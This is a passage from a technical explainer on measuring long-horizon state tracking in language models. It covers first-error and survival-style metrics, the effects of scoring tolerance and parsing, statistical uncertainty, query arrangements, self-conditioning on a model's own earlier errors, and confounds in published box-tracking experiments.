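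In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in maths tests. Models seemed to need worked examples partly because a common scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer and missed answers marked in another way. With the scoring corrected, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well without examples, while older and weaker models still benefited from them. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to the stronger models.

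Examples may still be necessary for tracking states. The maths models wrote out their reasoning, whereas Llama-3.1-70B had to give the contents directly on the box task, and it gained a lot from examples. Some of that gain may have come from learning the format. A tester can check by asking for the state before any step has changed it, with and without examples. If the examples help there too, at least part of their benefit is unrelated to tracking changes.

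## How do you find the first error from the answers?

After each query, the tester turns the model's reply into a list of facts and compares it with the reference state for that step. The first error, T, is the first step where the two differ. In the three-box example, T is 2 for Model A and 4 for Model B.

Some runs have no error. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small language models, also defines the first error as a minimum and leaves it undefined for these runs. A tester still has to include them when combining results. If 90 of 100 ten-step runs have no error and the other ten first go wrong at step 3, an average first error of 3 describes only the ten runs that failed.

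Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, treats an error-free run as *right-censored*. The tester knows only that any first error would have come after step 10. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses right-censoring for agents that could end a 20-step episode early. It counts an agent that never did so as having lasted at least 20 steps.

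*ARCHER* also divides T by the number of steps, which can help when comparing sequences of different lengths. However, a first error at step 5 of 10 scores 0.5, the same as one at step 50 of 100, which comes after 49 correct answers instead of four.

### Accuracy and hazard

Accuracy at step t is the share of all runs with a correct answer at that step. The *hazard* is the chance of a first error at step t among runs that have had none before:

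h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The two can move in different directions if some runs go wrong and later return to the correct state. Here are 100 invented runs of five steps:

| Step | No error before this step | First error at this step | Hazard | Correct again after an earlier error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 11.1% | 4 | 84% |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 10 | 80% |
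| 4 | 70 | 10 | 14.3% | 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 30 | 80% |

Accuracy stays at 80% from step 3 onwards, but another 20 runs go wrong for the first time at steps 4 and 5, and the hazard keeps rising. By the end, half of the runs have had an error, although 80% of the final answers are correct.

*Survival*, S(t), is the chance of having no error up to and including step t. To survive five steps, a run has to avoid a first error at each of them, so the probabilities multiply:

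S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In the table, this gives 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.833 = 0.5. When sequences have different lengths, each hazard should include only runs that reach the step without an earlier error. Multiplying the results this way is called the Kaplan–Meier method.

Recovering from errors can greatly increase accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model of an agent that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. Once wrong, it has a 5% chance per step of failing beyond repair. If it can never recover, it has about a 5% chance of being in a correct state after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, this rises to about 60%. But the chance of completing all 100 steps without any error is 0.97^100, or about 5%, in both cases.

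Recovery here means returning to the reference state, even if the answer is wrong again later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead counts a run as recovered only if the agent solves the whole task in the end.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a model applies every step correctly with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. The hazard is then always 1 − p, and the survival formula becomes:

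S(t) = p^t

To find the number of steps H at which survival has fallen to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this the *horizon length* and rounds it up to a whole step. For s = 0.5, a model with p = 0.99 has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of about 693. Raising accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, cuts errors to a tenth and makes runs last about ten times as long.

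Sinha and colleagues also assume that the model never corrects itself. This assumption matters if success means being right at the end, but not if it means making no errors along the way, because a later correction doesn't change when the first error happened.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if the hazard is constant, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%. A tester can check this prediction. With p = 0.99, survival falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. The paper argued that a constant hazard fits how AI agents' success rates decline as tasks take people longer, but its author, Ord, later concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

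*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these success rates can't establish a falling hazard, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. The same can happen with state tracking. Suppose half of the sequences have a 2% chance of a first error at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. The combined hazard falls from 11% at step 1 to about 4.5% at step 10 because most of the hard sequences have already gone wrong, even though the hazard for each sequence stays the same. Running each sequence several times would help to reveal the mixture, since some would keep failing early while others would rarely fail.

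The hazard may also rise during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual steps fell as a run went on. The hazard can also depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B 100 chains of small calculations, each step using the previous result, and ran every chain eight times at each of two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A follow-up experiment traced most of this effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A value of p measured on short sequences may therefore be too optimistic for long ones.

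Separate queries cause another problem for the formula. Each one makes the model work through the history again, so the query at step 10 gives it a new chance to misread step 1. If the model applies each update correctly with probability p, independently every time, it answers the query at step t correctly with probability p^t. To have no error in any of the first t queries, it has to get 1 + 2 + … + t updates right:

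S(t) = p^(t(t+1)/2)

With p = 0.99, survival then falls below half at step 12 instead of step 69. The actual step could be somewhere in between, because a model that misreads a step once may well misread it every time. With separate queries, the accuracy curve, not the survival curve, should be compared with p^t.

### Wrong answers and wrong updates

To avoid counting one mistake several times, as could happen with Model A, Sinha and colleagues check whether each update is correct given the model's own previous answer. Suppose the correct running totals are 5, 8, 6 and 10, and a model gives 5, 9, 7 and 11. Its last three answers are wrong, but only its second update is an error, because the model then correctly subtracts 2 and adds 4.

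The two definitions usually agree about the first error. Every answer before T matches the reference state, so the model's previous answer was correct and a wrong answer at T must reflect a wrong update. This reasoning holds only if the tester queries the model after every step, asks about the whole state, and requires an exact match. If the tester asks only about Box 1, for example, a mistake about Box 2 may stay hidden until the two boxes swap contents.

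With numerical answers, testers often accept small differences, and then the definitions can disagree. In this example, a number starts at 50 and doubles at each step, and the model's calculation is always about 0.4% too high:

| Step | Reference state | Model's answer | Difference from reference | Error in this update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 200 | 201.6 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
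| 3 | 400 | 404.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 800 | 812.8 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

If the tester allows a 1% difference from the reference state, the first error is at step 3. If the tester instead allows a 1% error in each update, there is no error. If each update must be accurate to within 0.1%, the first error is at step 1.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) applied both definitions to arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, using ten models that usually wrote out their intermediate results. When steps were judged by the models' own previous values, the average share of steps before the first error fell from 88.8% in the shortest procedures to 28.4% in the longest. The share fell from 94.7% to 36.1% when steps were judged against the reference values.

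The first definition looks stricter only because Panda and colleagues allowed a 0.1% difference for updates but 1% for the comparison with the reference. When they used 0.1% for both, all 15 models did slightly better under the first definition, which uses the model's own values and so doesn't penalise rounding errors that build up. Magistral Small's score under this definition rose from 51.7% to 85.1% when the tolerance for updates increased from 0.1% to 1%. A first error in numerical work is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the tolerance.

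After the first error, a wrong update can also produce a correct answer. If the totals in the earlier example had been 5, 9 and 6, the third answer would be correct even though 9 minus 2 is 7. Sinha and colleagues drew the numbers in their task from −99 to 99 to make such lucky corrections unlikely. Lucky corrections are much more likely in Yang and Ettinger's task, where every fact is either true or false.

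Judging updates makes most sense with in-conversation queries, where the model can build on its previous answer. With separate queries, what looks like a wrong update may only mean that the model worked through the same history twice and got different results.

### False first errors

A single bad reply can set T, and later correct replies won't change it. If 1% of replies are unreadable for reasons unrelated to the task, accuracy at each step falls by only about one percentage point. But by step 20, 18% of runs will have at least one unreadable reply, which will look like an error.

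Parsing failures can be much more common than that. In Panda and colleagues' experiment, replies without a readable answer made up 28.8% of incorrect answers on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step ones. Some replies contain an answer but break a strict format rule. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total was allowed. They counted this as an error because the model was doing its working in the space meant for the answer.

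A more lenient parser can recover some unreadable answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one that repaired common formatting mistakes when estimating how often models got single steps right. It also helps to record unreadable replies separately, so that the tester can calculate T twice, once counting them all as wrong and once counting them all as right. Zhao did something similar with gpt-oss-20b, which gave no readable answer in 69 of 800 runs of 96 steps. With these runs counted as failures, the model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often than when the task ended at step 48. With them all counted as successes on those steps, the gap was still at least 22.8 points.

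Random sampling is another source of false first errors. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Yang and Ettinger used OpenAI's default settings, which allow this randomness. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time at every step would make its first error by step 14 in more than half of runs.

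Asking the same question several times at each step can help distinguish an occasional slip from a consistent failure. The tester should choose the number of repeats beforehand and use it at every step. Repeating only the questions the model got wrong, and ignoring an error if the second answer is right, would make the first error appear later. Turning off random sampling makes the answers more repeatable, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different answer.

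Testers can also miss errors by giving credit for unchanged facts. In the box-and-key task, a tester who accepts any answer with 90% of the facts right would never find an error in a model that copied the previous correct state. Copying a state from d steps ago scores 100% − 10d% on State-EM, so this baseline falls to 50% after five steps.

Requiring the whole state to match solves the problem in that task, but not in every task. For example, two identical swaps cancel out, so a copy of the state from before the first swap is completely correct. To guard against this, a tester can write a small program that always repeats the last reference state in the prompt, and score it the same way as the model. Steps where the program scores well are poor evidence that the model is tracking state.

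### How many runs are enough?

The standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n independent runs, is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 50 runs and an accuracy of 50%, it is about 7 percentage points. Halving that would take 200 runs.

Even this formula can be too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that the usual error bars tend to be much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model gets all 50 answers right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true error rate of 5% would get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

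Answers from the same run tend to be right or wrong together, so querying more steps reduces uncertainty less than adding more runs. Fifty runs of ten steps produce 500 answers, but if the answers within each run were always all right or all wrong, the standard error would still be about 7 points, not the 2.2 points that the formula gives for 500 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions can make standard errors more than three times as large. One solution is to resample whole runs, keeping all the answers from each run together, and see how much the result varies.

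Random sequence lengths make the later hazards especially uncertain. In Yang and Ettinger's test with two demonstrations, probably only about six sequences reached the last step, and perhaps none of them had been error-free until then. That would leave almost no data for estimating the hazard at that step. Making every sequence the same length helps, but the number of error-free runs still shrinks, so the tester should report how many remain at each step.

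### Fewer queries

Querying after every step takes much more computation as sequences get longer, because each prompt repeats the earlier steps. For a sequence of n steps, the model reads a total of 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps, or roughly n²/2. A 100-step sequence means reading 5,050 steps, as well as the instructions 100 times. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gives the same kind of formula for a language model that reads the log of a failed run one entry at a time, looking for the decisive mistake. That model stops when it finds one, which reduces the amount it reads. A tester can also stop at the first error, but then won't learn whether the tested model recovers from it.

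Binary search needs far fewer queries than asking after every step. If the final answer is wrong, the tester asks about the middle of the sequence. If that answer is also wrong, the tester searches the first half, and otherwise the second. Repeating this narrows the search to a single step after about log₂(n) queries, which is seven for a sequence of 100 steps.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses this method on written solutions to maths problems. It tests a point in a solution by having a model complete the rest several times and checking how often the result is correct. The repeats take more computation, but they make one unlucky reply less likely to send the search in the wrong direction. In the paper's example, three rounds are enough to place the first error at step 7. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a version for the logs of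 failed agent runs that needs less computation, in which a language model judges which half contains the mistake.

Binary search is only guaranteed to find the first error if every answer after it is also wrong. Take an eight-step run with wrong answers at steps 3, 7 and 8. The search tests step 4, finds a correct answer and skips steps 1 to 3. It then tests steps 6 and 7 and reports an error at step 7. The answer does change from right to wrong there, but the first error came four steps earlier.

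A tester could query every step in a small sample of runs to check whether wrong answers later become right. If they almost never do, binary search should be safe for the remaining runs. It still won't produce an accuracy curve or show how often runs recover.

When the aim is only to estimate p, testing a random selection of steps takes less computation than either method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move between pegs. The error rate per step changed little as the number of disks grew, which gives some support for using the horizon formula. To have even a 50% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a model would have to average no more than about one error in every 1.4 million steps.

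## Does it matter whether the model sees its earlier answers, later steps or written work?

Two queries about the same step of the same sequence can be different tasks for the model if the text before the question differs. Separate queries, which Yang and Ettinger probably used, leave out the model's earlier answers, whereas in-conversation queries keep them. A *retrospective query* asks about an earlier state when later steps are already in the prompt.

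Here is how a query about step 2 of the three-box example could look in each arrangement. The words in bold are the model's answer to an earlier query.

| Arrangement | Text before the model's answer about step 2 |
|---|---|
| Separate query | Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 holds an apple, and Box 3 is empty. Step 1: Put the bell into Box 3. Step 2: Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. What does each box hold now? |
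| In-conversation query | Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 holds an apple, and Box 3 is empty. Step 1: Put the bell into Box 3. What does each box hold now? **Book / apple / bell.** Step 2: Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. What does each box hold now? |
| Retrospective query | Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 holds an apple, and Box 3 is empty. Step 1: Put the bell into Box 3. Step 2: Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. Step 3: Put the coin into Box 3. Step 4: Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. What did each box hold after step 2? |

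If the model is queried at step 10 without seeing its earlier answers, it has to combine ten updates. In a conversation, it can apply one update to its answer from step 9, which serves as a written record of the state. If that answer is wrong, a model that relies on it will get step 10 wrong even if it applies the last update correctly.

### A counter that follows the last answer

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found both effects with a counter, one of the simplest possible states. Qwen3-8B received 400 records, one per message, and had to number each one in its reply while doing a few other small tasks. Its replies stayed in the conversation, and it never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

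Serval then changed one of the model's replies, around step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The model was evidently relying on its last answer rather than counting the records again. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it could count 300 records in a separate query.

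A single correction was less reliable. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before every message, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. Serval gave it the correct count once, just after the first error. The model then counted correctly for at least five steps in eight of those 15 runs, but later lost count again in four of the eight.

### The running-sum experiment

After Serval's alteration, the model carried the wrong value forward but still added 1 correctly each time. *Self-conditioning* is a different problem, in which a model makes more new errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to detect it.

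In their task, the prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a numerical value. The tester then sends one word per turn, and the model has to look up the word's value, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Because each word determines the next step and the dictionary supplies the values, the model doesn't have to plan anything or recall facts from training.

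Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3 on 100 sequences. All except the smallest model in each family got the first total right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, so more than half of its runs contained at least one error by then. By the horizon formula, this implies an average accuracy of at most about 95% per step.

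The errors came mainly from having to look up values and keep a running total at the same time. Over long conversations, the models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, they did much better than on the full task but slowly got worse.

The fall in step accuracy over a run could be due to the length of the conversation or to the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

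| Comparison | What differs | What a drop in accuracy indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 and turn 100, with every earlier answer correct | Length of the conversation | Difficulty with long contexts |
| Turn 100 with correct earlier answers and turn 100 with some wrong ones | Correctness of the earlier answers | Self-conditioning |

Length and self-conditioning both lowered accuracy. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Greater size largely solved this problem but did not reduce self-conditioning. Much larger models that answered without reasoning first (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in that history rose.

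Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from worked examples. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text may follow a list of wrong totals with another wrong total. The errors in this experiment were artificial, so a model's own errors might have a larger or smaller effect.

Removing older turns, including the model's answers, from the context helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer, and shorter windows worked better. The model can do without those turns because it needs only the latest total to continue. Removing them would fail in a box task where each answer covers only one box, because the model would lose the steps that affected the other boxes. Asking models to check their earlier totals before continuing helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking soon filled their context windows. Qwen3 models in their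 reasoning mode hardly benefited.

### Correcting the history of an agent

A tester can use a corrected history, replacing every wrong answer with the reference state before asking the next question. Each query then tests one update from a correct starting point. This works in a box story because the boxes exist only in the text.

An AI agent that uses tools also changes things outside its conversation, and editing the text doesn't undo those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had saved a wrong value in a planning task, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In one version, they altered the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, but left the wrong one in place. The models then got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% when the history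 was unaltered.

When Pakhomov and colleagues instead added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after an equally long note with no useful content. Both the altered history and the helpful note contained the correct value. To test an agent from a correct starting point, a tester therefore has to correct the saved data as well as the conversation.

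### Models that reason before answering

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition in thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues removed the reasoning from earlier turns, kept only the answers, and noticed that the models' new reasoning did not refer back to them. If a model works out the total again from the words, a query inside the conversation is much like a separate one. The result comes from one family of models, so other thinking models may behave differently.

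Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working still did worse when the history contained errors. The history had to include working, because the models stopped showing theirs if earlier turns had none. Changing only the earlier answers would have left correct working above a wrong total, so Sinha and colleagues used a program to write faulty working that matched the wrong answers.

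There is good reason to avoid showing a model working that contradicts the answer after it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, its own correct working followed by a wrong answer, and the model adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time.

Removing earlier reasoning can also make a model perform worse. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 calls to simple tools, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each of 64 rounds to the next. With its earlier reasoning in the context, it produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished through one provider. It produced no code in another 71 runs, though some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian stopped.

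Without its earlier reasoning, the model almost never succeeded. Moving the same words into its visible replies didn't help, and it usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. A lack of information can't explain that failure. The model may need its reasoning to appear in the same part of the context as it did in training. The Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning, so testers should report whether they keep it in the conversation and not assume that either choice is neutral.

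### How many steps fit into one reply?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words at once and asked for the final total. They searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, the results were far higher:

| Model | Longest list |
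|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

These figures date from September 2025, and newer models have replaced all four. Pai and Xian's 196 calls are a more recent result on a long calculation, but the numbers aren't comparable because each round of MD5 needs the result of the previous one, whereas a model can add a list of numbers in any order and doesn't need the running total at each point.

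To check whether this made the task too easy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices, whose product depends on their order. Models that answered directly could not reliably multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again let models handle much longer sequences.

### The effect of written steps

Hou and colleagues measured how much written work matters by giving 18 models the same questions with and without it. Each of their 60 main questions gives three people's starting scores, lists three, five or seven changes, and asks for one person's final score. Each question is a separate query, with the same 16-token limit and one-number rule as before.

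Models answered 31.7% of the main questions correctly, compared with 84.9% of other questions that needed only one update. When Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked the models to write out their steps and put the answer on the last line, accuracy on the main questions rose to 88.0%.

Both the limit on reply length and the instructions had changed, so Hou and colleagues also tested the larger limit with the original instructions. The table shows how many of 60 answers were correct for some of the models, taking the last number in each reply as the answer.

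| Model | 16 tokens, original instructions | 512 tokens, original instructions | 512 tokens, asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 35 | 60 |
| Command R7B | 13 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 55 | 59 |
| All 18 models | 33% | 51% | 88% |

Opus, Sonnet and Falcon3-3B usually reached the 16-token limit. GPT-5.2, Haiku and Command R7B never did, so raising it made little difference, but they improved when the instructions asked for steps.

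The gain from written steps does not seem to be only a matter of format. The limit cut off 217 of the 1,080 replies in total, but the 11 models whose replies it never cut off still improved from 42% to 88%, almost the same final score as the whole group.

Reply format explains even less of the error on longer sequences. Accuracy with 16 tokens fell from 44.4% after three updates to 0.8% after 100, and no model exceeded 10% from 50 updates onwards. At 100 updates, 326 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, as required, but it was wrong.

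These scores are for models answering directly. Hou and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning and used no reasoning mode for the others, so the results don't show the limits of what recent models can track. The scores with written steps come closer to showing those limits, but 12 of the 18 models got all 60 questions right, so sequences of seven updates are too short to distinguish those 12.

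Weaker models benefit less from writing things down. The three smallest in the study, with about a billion parameters or fewer, got only about a third of the answers right even with written steps. Rezaee and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 8B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 struggled to use their context for notes after a certain number of updates.

### Asking about the past

Hou and colleagues used retrospective queries in the experiment where accuracy fell from 53.3% after a person's first change to 30.0% after the third. The model saw the same nine-step sequence each time, and only the step named in the question changed, so a longer list of steps can't explain the lower scores for later states.

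They also can't come from models always giving the final score. The third state was the person's final one, so that shortcut would have made the third question the easiest. But models did sometimes report the wrong moment. When asked about the second state, they gave the first in 47 replies and the final one in 19.

The averages hide large differences between models. Each had 20 questions about each state:

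| Model | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's scores decline, as one would expect if more updates are harder to combine. Haiku shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had trouble ignoring later changes. Sonnet's zeros again result from the 16-token limit. Five models ran out of tokens in most of their replies in this and a related test, so the averages understate how well models can answer such questions.

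*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) offers a possible reason why models report the wrong moment. It studied eight models on conversations in which a user requests something, such as a restaurant booking, and may later change a detail. After a change, hidden-state probes choosing between the old and new values could still identify the old value at the place where the user had mentioned it, with 87% to 90% accuracy. The corresponding figures for the new value were 89% to 94%.

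The old value also still affected the models' choices after an update. When Dokme and Heck prevented a model from using the text that stated the old value, its preference for that value fell by a little under half as much as it did when the value was current. An update evidently adds a new value without erasing the old one, and the model has to select between them. Ordinary queries require the newest value and retrospective queries require an older one, so a model could be good at one kind and bad at the other.

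### Choosing an arrangement

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Can the model work out the state from the steps alone? | Separate queries |
| When does a continuing conversation first go wrong? | In-conversation queries with the model's own answers left in place |
| Can the model apply one more step to a correct state? | In-conversation queries with every wrong answer corrected |
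| Do earlier errors cause new ones? | The same conversation with correct earlier answers and with wrong ones |
| Can the model identify an earlier state despite later changes? | Retrospective queries |

Retrospective queries are convenient because a tester can write one long prompt and change only the question at the end, but they make errors harder to locate. A wrong answer about step 2 could mean that the model misapplied step 2 or that it included something from step 3. A separate query avoids this ambiguity because it leaves out step 3.

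In each arrangement, the tester also chooses whether the model may write out its work. To learn whether the model can give the state directly, the tester has to prevent it from writing out steps while leaving enough room for a complete answer. The tester should let it write out steps if the goal is to learn whether it can do the task at all.

### Testing the effect of the queries themselves

Querying a model during the conversation can change the result the tester wants to explain. Suppose a model usually fails when asked only about step 10. If it is queried after every step, it may write notes that lead to the right answer, or it may make an early error that makes its later answers wrong. In either case, the first error in the conversation may not explain the original failure.

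A question can also affect a model even if the answer contains no error. *Don't Ask* (2026) asked eight models to rate their own states and used hidden-state probes to compare their activations before and after the question. Averaged over conversations, a measure of "wellbeing" fell by 2.6 to 2.9 standard deviations for each of six questions. Questions about boxes may have a smaller effect, but testers can't assume they are harmless.

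The remedy is to ask the same final question about the same sequences with and without the intermediate queries. Two more versions help to explain any difference:

| Before the final question, the context contains | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| The steps, with no intermediate queries | How the model does without interruption |
| The steps in separate messages, each followed by a neutral reply such as "OK" | Whether splitting up the steps matters |
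| The steps, the intermediate queries and the model's own answers | The overall effect of querying after every step |
| The steps, the intermediate queries and correct answers | How much the model's own errors cost it |

The tester should compare the results sequence by sequence. Suppose the model gets 25 of 100 sequences right only with the intermediate queries and 5 right only without them. The queries then raise accuracy by 20 percentage points. If they had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

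Several experiments come close to this control. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words the same but varied the number of turns, and so how many intermediate totals the model had to give. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very short or very long ones. Giving more intermediate answers did not consistently help or hurt.

*ChainWorld* (2026) tested agents on chains of desktop computer tasks, giving them the tasks either one at a time or all at once. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains when given one task at a time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain. This is only a loose parallel to intermediate-state probing, because the agents had to do the tasks rather than report a state, and they could divide their effort differently when they knew the whole list.

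Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead removed models' earlier replies from existing conversations. This improved accuracy on maths problems that users revealed piece by piece, though not to the level that models reach when they see the whole problem at once. In ordinary conversations, it slightly lowered the quality of the replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the harmful case as an inequality:

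P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages)

In state tracking, showing a model its earlier answers could help or hurt. A model too weak to combine ten updates may need those answers, while a model that can combine the updates may only be exposed to its own mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the content of old replies mattered or only their length. They took 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 had carried over something unsuitable from earlier, such as a false fact or faulty code. When they replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length and ran the model again, the problem disappeared in all 96. This suggests that content matters, but the test was bound to favour that conclusion because it included only replies that had gone wrong, and a model can't copy a mistake that is no longer in its context.

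None of these experiments varies only whether the model answers questions along the way, with the steps and the final question held fixed. Testers who run both separate and in-conversation queries can almost make this comparison already, because the last separate query asks the final question without the intermediate ones. They only need to use the same wording in both and add the version with neutral replies.

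## Can the pattern of errors show what caused them?

To find out why ChatGPT's answers got worse as the steps accumulated, Yang and Ettinger started some sequences from a later state and compared consecutive answers. They concluded that complicated states were not the only problem and that ChatGPT had "non-persistent in-context memory", but the evidence supports only the first conclusion.

### Starting from a later state

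After one step, two of the 20 facts are true, and after seven steps, 14 are. The longer list of open boxes might be harder for a model to report, however the boxes came to be open. Yang and Ettinger tested this with *compressed initialization*, in which they removed some early steps and used the resulting state as the starting point. If the removed steps opened BOX-3, BOX-7 and BOX-1, the story begins with those boxes open and their keys taken. According to the README for Yang's code, they removed three steps, or possibly up to three, since the setting is named as a maximum.

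The table shows Step-EM after the last step. The intervals assume 50 independent samples in each setting.

| Symbols | Demonstrations | Full sequence | Early steps skipped | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 22% | 46% | 24 (6 to 42) |
| English | 5 | 36% | 60% | 24 (5 to 43) |
| Invented | 2 | 19% | 48% | 29 (11 to 47) |
| Invented | 5 | 52% | 54% | 2 (−18 to 22) |

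Skipping steps helped in three of the four settings. In the fourth, with invented symbols and five demonstrations, it made almost no difference, although 50 samples are too few to rule out a sizeable gain.

A seven-step sequence with two demonstrations shows why this counts against complexity as the only cause. Yang and Ettinger compared prompts like versions A and D below. B and C are additional versions that would help explain a difference between A and D.

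| Version | Steps described | Correct states shown | Distance from the last reference state | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Full sequence | 7 | After steps 0 and 1 | 6 | Long |
| B. Full sequence with later states shown | 7 | After steps 3 and 4 | 3 | Long |
| C. Irrelevant text in place of steps 1 to 3 | 4 | After steps 3 and 4 | 3 | Long |
| D. Steps 1 to 3 skipped | 4 | After steps 3 and 4 | 3 | Short |

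All four versions have the same correct answer, which contains 14 true facts. If only the complexity of that answer made the task difficult, a model would do equally well on versions A and D.

But D also has fewer updates, a shorter prompt and a more recent reference state, and any of these could explain a better score. Comparing A with B would test the effect of distance, comparing B with C would test the effect of the number of updates described, and comparing C with D would test the effect of prompt length. Yang and Ettinger attribute the decline to the growing number of steps, which in their design increases all three.

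The published scores also average over sequences of different lengths instead of pairing sequences by final state. Skipping steps must have shortened some sequences, because a normal sequence with two demonstrations can have nine steps, and adding three skipped steps would require 12 boxes when there are only ten. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a different mix of lengths. A state with more true facts also isn't always harder to report, since one with 18 true facts has only two exceptions.

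Rezaee and colleagues varied the size of the state directly by adding more people to a problem. Accuracy didn't drop, though they had expected it to. They suggest this may be because, with more people, a question more often concerns two who haven't moved, so the model can answer from the starting positions.

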